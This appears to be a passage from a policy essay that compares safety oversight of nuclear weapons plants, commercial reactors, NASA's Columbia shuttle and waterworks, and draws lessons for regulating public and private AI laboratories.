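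As owner, the department also resisted outside regulation. It argued that the country's hazardous waste law did not cover its weapons plants, but a federal judge in Tennessee rejected the argument in 1984. Ohio then tried to fine the department for past pollution at its Fernald uranium plant. In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had no such power, and Congress had to change the waste law before states could fine federal facilities.

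Private owners did no better than public ones in the same conditions. *Forgotten Exposures* (Makhijani, Franke and Zerriffi, 2000) examined three privately owned and operated factories that processed uranium for the weapons programme in the 1940s and 1950s. Working conditions were very poor, and many workers received radiation doses far above the standards of the time. The weapons programme bought the product, and outsiders knew little about what happened inside the factories.

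### The regulator that left the bomb factories behind

A 1954 law made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for making nuclear weapons, promoting private nuclear power, and protecting the public from that industry's hazards. A history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its successor as regulator, describes these jobs as "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". The Atomic Energy Commission gave priority to weapons and promotion, and the public gradually lost confidence in its safety work.

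Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in January 1975 with the power to license commercial reactors and shut them down. A separate agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, took over research and the weapons plants. The reform therefore gave private reactors an independent regulator but left the government to regulate its own weapons plants. People living near Hanford learned in 1986 that the site had released radioactive iodine. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board for the weapons plants, but the board can only make recommendations, and the energy secretary may reject them.

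The new regulator did not prevent accidents straight away. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama burned for more than six hours. It disabled all of the emergency cooling systems for one reactor and most of those for another, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*. Inspectors had already raised concerns in writing about the plant's electrical cables. The plant belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public company that had fought the environmental laws. Four years later a privately owned reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

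Scrutiny before a reactor opened seems to have improved safety in the long run. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors whose operating licences took longer to review later had fewer reportable safety events, even after controlling for many other factors. The longer review may have been the cause, or it may have been something else about those plants. Reviews also took longer when state governments took part.

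### Columbia

NASA, the US space agency, has no shareholders and sells almost nothing. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam weighing less than a kilogram broke off the fuel tank of its space shuttle Columbia and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle returned to Earth 16 days later, hot gas entered through the hole and Columbia broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, an independent panel, concluded that NASA's culture contributed as much to the accident as the foam did. The shuttle's designers had specified that no debris should hit it. But foam had come loose on 65 of the 79 flights for which there were photographs, and because every crew had come home, managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit a booster rocket, and NASA kept flying without first dealing with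 the cause.

The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in ten years. NASA had also promised to finish a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to the date. Grounding the shuttles to fix the foam would have made NASA miss that deadline.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for photographs of the wing, and managers did not get them. To estimate the damage, engineers used a computer model based on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam that had hit the wing. They also had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, instead of the usual requirement to prove that it was safe. NASA's safety staff could do little about this, because their funding came from the programme they were checking. The accident investigation board thought that a second shuttle might have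 been able to rescue the crew if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

A private company can make the same mistakes. Boeing was under heavy commercial pressure to get its 737 MAX into service. It relied on flight-control software that could push the plane's nose down after a single sensor failed. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees.

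### What the cases share

| Case | Could an outsider stop the work? | Could the public see the safety record? | Main pressure | What a failure cost the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plants, until the 1980s | No | No | Cold War production targets | Very little at the time |
| Space shuttle | No | In part | A launch schedule and a shrinking budget | A shuttle, its crew and more than two years without flights |
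| Commercial US reactors after 1975 | Yes | Largely | Costs and electricity prices | Up to $1 million a day in lost sales, if the owner sold at market prices |
| Public US waterworks | Seldom, since people need the water | Yes, in yearly reports | Voters' dislike of higher bills | Occasional fines, which the public pays |

The plants with no outside regulator, no public record and almost no penalty had the worst safety results. Four cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most, and the weapons plants and the shuttle may not be typical, since they are famous because they went wrong. But Boeing and the private uranium factories suggest that changing the owner would not have been enough.

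### How far AI resembles a reactor or a waterworks

The US has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models but can't stop their release, and American officials delayed GPT-5.6 through informal pressure. If Congress created such a regulator and also funded a public laboratory, it might repeat its mistake of 1974 and regulate the companies but exempt the government's own work, probably in the name of national security. To prevent this, the law would have to cover the public laboratory explicitly.

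A government that owns a laboratory could weaken the regulator that oversees it. France's government owns the company that runs the country's reactors, and in 2024 it reorganised the system that oversees their safety. In *Gouvernance de la sûreté nucléaire en France*, Lorino asks whether the reform puts cost and speed ahead of safety, and what will happen to the openness to citizens that has grown over 20 years.

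A national AI project would have good reasons to keep its model weights secret, as the weapons plants did with bomb designs. But officials could have told people living near Hanford about the radioactive iodine it released without revealing how to build a bomb. An AI laboratory could likewise publish reports of its accidents and the number of its unresolved warnings while keeping its weights and the details of any working attack secret.

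Openness also has limits, as France's local commissions show. Bizet, Bonev and Leveque explain in *The effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety and compliance* that these groups of elected officials and knowledgeable residents can investigate a nuclear site and inform the public, but have no power over its managers. In data going back to 1978, the researchers found that local monitoring made plants more likely to report their own failures as the rules require, but had little or no direct effect on safety. An AI developer that starts to report honestly may therefore look more dangerous at first than one that doesn't.

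NASA's experience with deadlines applies to AI more easily than lessons about reactors or pipes, because it concerns how people behave. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call team let a test continue after an alert, much as NASA kept flying after the October foam strike. OpenAI later required staff to pause after severe alerts, which puts the burden of proof back on those who want to continue; NASA had shifted it to those who wanted to stop. A public laboratory could adopt the same rule, but it would be hard to keep if a president had promised a model by a certain date.

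Penalizing a public AI laboratory is harder than penalizing a company. A reactor that is shut down earns nothing, and a company loses sales when its model is taken off the market. A public laboratory that releases its models for free has no sales to lose, and taxpayers would pay any fine. The penalty would have to be something else, such as removing the laboratory's managers or reducing its next allocation of computing time. Private owners aren't always fully liable either. Congress, for example, limited what reactor owners owe after an accident. Dubin and Rothwell's *Preparing for the Improbable* found that insurance premiums based on each reactor's risk would produce more safety than equal payments from every owner. To set such premiums for AI companies, insurers would first need a way to tell which models are riskier.

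The comparison with older industries is weakest when it comes to measuring safety. Inspectors know which bacteria to look for in drinking water, and reactor operators all count emergency shutdowns in the same way. AI developers have no agreed list of dangerous failures, and a new model may fail in ways that the last one could not. NASA's computer model for foam damage shows the risk of relying on tests done at a smaller scale. Even with standard measures and decades of records, the reactor studies could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly.

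There are also far too few observations of AI laboratories for a study like those of power plants and waterworks. Konisky and Teodoro had more than 49,000 yearly observations of power plants and hospitals. A single public AI laboratory that averaged one serious incident every two years would have two or three in five years, and chance alone could easily halve or double that number.

One argument in the water study favours public ownership of AI. Galiani and colleagues accept that private owners may let quality slip when nobody can write the required quality into a contract and check it. They think regulators can manage this problem for water, because its quality is easy to measure. An AI contract can require certain tests, but nobody can yet define a safe frontier model precisely enough to know whether a company has delivered one. A public manager has less reason than a company to quietly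 cut safety work, because the company would keep the savings and the manager could not. But NASA's managers couldn't keep any savings either, and they still tolerated the foam strikes, partly because they had a launch date to meet.
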